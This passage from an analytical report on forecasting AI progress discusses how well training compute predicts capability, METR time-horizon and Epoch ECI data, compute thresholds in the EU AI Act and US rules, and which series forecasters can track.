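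The gaps depend on whether a model is open and when it was released, so an analyst can't fill them in as if they were random. Estimating the missing compute from benchmark scores would be circular. No open-weight model in the sample has a time horizon, so an analyst can't use the sample to check whether open and closed models follow the same relationship.

Researchers can still fit capability against time, as Epoch AI does with the ECI. Costa accepts that such a forecast can be useful. But it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue, so it can't be used to estimate how much progress would slow if training compute grew twofold a year instead of fivefold. That is the most important question if chips run short.

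The capability measurements also have problems. METR revised its test. For seven systems measured on both versions, each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval: 1.02 to 1.39). Joining the two series without an adjustment could change the apparent growth rate by about a fifth. Detecting a 10% discrepancy would take around 31 systems measured on both versions. METR also produced 52 of the 71 substantive measurements in Costa's record, so errors in its tasks or methods could affect all 52.

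Costa chose the 62 systems by hand, so the percentages describe only those systems. A broader capability measure could be matched with more compute figures. The ECI data, for instance, includes many open models with published inputs. That would still leave out most closed frontier models, which are the ones forecasters usually care about.

### Ranking models by compute

Training compute remains a good guide to capability when models differ greatly in compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models and 45% among those from major developers. For the best-scoring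 models, they attribute 80–90% of performance differences to compute.

Software improvements shared across the industry also reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last periods, or about 3.4-fold a year measured between their midpoints. Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release period, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as the one at the 10th.

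That spread makes it possible to estimate how often the model with more compute should win. The table assumes that both models come from the same developer and period and that efficiency follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale.

| Difference in training compute | Chance that the model with more compute scores higher |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% |
| 5 times | 78% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

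GPT-5's win over GPT-4.5 is not very surprising given these figures. With a fivefold difference in training compute, the model trained with less should win about one time in five, even without any general progress in the months between the two runs. Ranking two models by compute alone would rarely be wrong if the difference were a hundredfold.

The 80–90% figure deserves more caution. Mertens and colleagues name Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 as the best models of the first and last periods, and say that frontier compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. If that is the increase between these two models, GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, some 16 times the estimate from its hardware. The hardware estimate gives an increase of only about 300-fold. Compute would then still contribute nearly three times as much as shared software progress, a smaller lead than the paper suggests. The data also end in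 March 2025, before o3 and GPT-5, so they cover little of the period in which reasoning models led.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators have used training compute as a proxy for capability because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. Under the EU's AI Act, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Developers can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself. The obligations have applied since August 2025, and breaches can now lead to fines.

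In the United States, the training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations has moved from federal to state rules. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above it, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, issued the same month, would have restricted exports of such models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

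The number of models above these thresholds is uncertain even for past years. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. It gave only nine of the 33 estimates its highest precision grade. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) both projected rapid growth in the number of such models.

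| Source | Date | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2027 | – | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (90% interval: 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval: 45 to 148) |

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP points to the low end of Epoch AI's range. Both forecasts count models rather than legal obligations. They leave out most modified versions of existing models, and some of the models they include may never be on sale in the EU.

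The larger problem is that many capable models are below the lines.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Probably below 10²⁵ | 146.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | April 2026 | About 6.5 × 10²³ | 145.0 |
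| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴, pretraining only | 149.2 |

The Qwen figure assumes that Alibaba pretrained the model, which has 3 billion active parameters, on 36 trillion tokens, the same number it used for Qwen3. Even with ten times as many tokens, pretraining would take less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's score may somewhat overstate its capability, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. But such optimisation is unlikely to explain all of its 16-point lead over Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute is well above the EU's threshold.

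The 10²⁶ line has the same weakness. Every 2026 Claude model in Epoch AI's September data scores above 152, so some models that Anthropic trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP are almost certainly far more capable than GPT-4.5, which was trained with more.

Software progress makes a fixed compute threshold less selective each year. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP can match one trained two years earlier with about 9 × 10²⁵. If it improves tenfold a year, the same model can match one trained two years earlier with about 10²⁷. Meanwhile, as training budgets grow, more models exceed the threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable.

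Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a model could drop out of scope without becoming any safer, because someone else had trained one with more compute. The regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which developers no longer publish.

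Limiting compute may do little to slow the software progress that erodes these thresholds. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, or with only eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the original Transformer took just 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. However, Barnett counts every innovation equally and includes only experiments reported in the original papers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear only at scale, a cap could delay the benefits of an innovation without preventing its discovery.

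A compute threshold still works as a first filter for very large training runs. Falling below it is a poor reason to exempt a small model from testing, particularly one distilled from a larger model or trained heavily with reinforcement learning.

### What to record and when to change a forecast

A forecaster can keep a useful record with six series, most of which take little time to update.

| Series | How often to update | What to note with it |
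|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | Monthly | Download date, error range and reasoning setting |
| METR time horizon | At each major release | Test version, and the horizons at 50% and 80% success |
| Training compute of the largest runs | Quarterly | Stages counted, method and 90% range |
| Developers' chips, power and research spending | Quarterly | Whether the figure covers training, customers or both |
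| Largest total and active parameter counts | Twice a year | Whether each count is published, leaked or inferred |
| Least compute that reaches a fixed ECI score, such as 145 | Twice a year | Whether the developer used distillation |

The download date matters because Epoch AI recalculates all ECI scores together as new results come in. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in the data from 1 September 2026, but Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page showed 152 in early December. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the current pace, so comparing a new score with an old download can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't.

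The same page lists 173 as the best score of any model. The September trend line predicted 168.8 for that date, with a 90% interval of 165.2 to 175.0. The score is above the prediction but within the interval, and some of the excess may come from the recalculation. This result does not yet justify changing a forecast, but two record-setting models in a row above the interval would, if all scores came from the same download.

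If 5 ECI points still correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizons, a rise of 14 points a year means that time horizons should double about every four months. If they grew much more slowly for a year while the ECI stayed on trend, developers might be improving models' benchmark scores faster than their ability to do long tasks. Forecasts of when AI will do extended work without supervision should then move later.

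Suppose instead that a developer uses ten times the compute and the new model scores no higher than the old one. The forecaster should first check the compute estimate, which could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even if the estimate is right, the spread that Mertens and colleagues found implies that a result like this should happen about 13% of the time. The chance of two developers independently getting such a result is below 2%, so if that happened, the forecaster should expect less from future increases in compute.

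Compute can also stall while scores keep rising, which is close to what happened with GPT-5. This is a reason to leave a forecast for the next year unchanged. For later years, the lower end of the forecast range should drop, because reinforcement learning compute cannot keep growing faster than pretraining compute indefinitely, and some software gains may need larger training runs.

A jump in total parameters alone should change expectations about memory and serving costs, but not about capability. If active parameters also rise, the estimate of training compute probably needs to go up.

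Small models affect a different forecast: how quickly a capability spreads. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145.0 about a year after the world's best model had a similar score. If that delay shortened to six months, the frontier would still reach a given level on the same date, but regulators would have half as long before many more developers could reach it too.

Costa recommends that forecasters also decide in advance how they will test their predictions, including what they will do if a benchmark changes. They could start with the prediction from Epoch AI's September fit that a model setting a new ECI record on 1 January 2027 should score between 166.2 and 176.4, on the scale as it stood in September.
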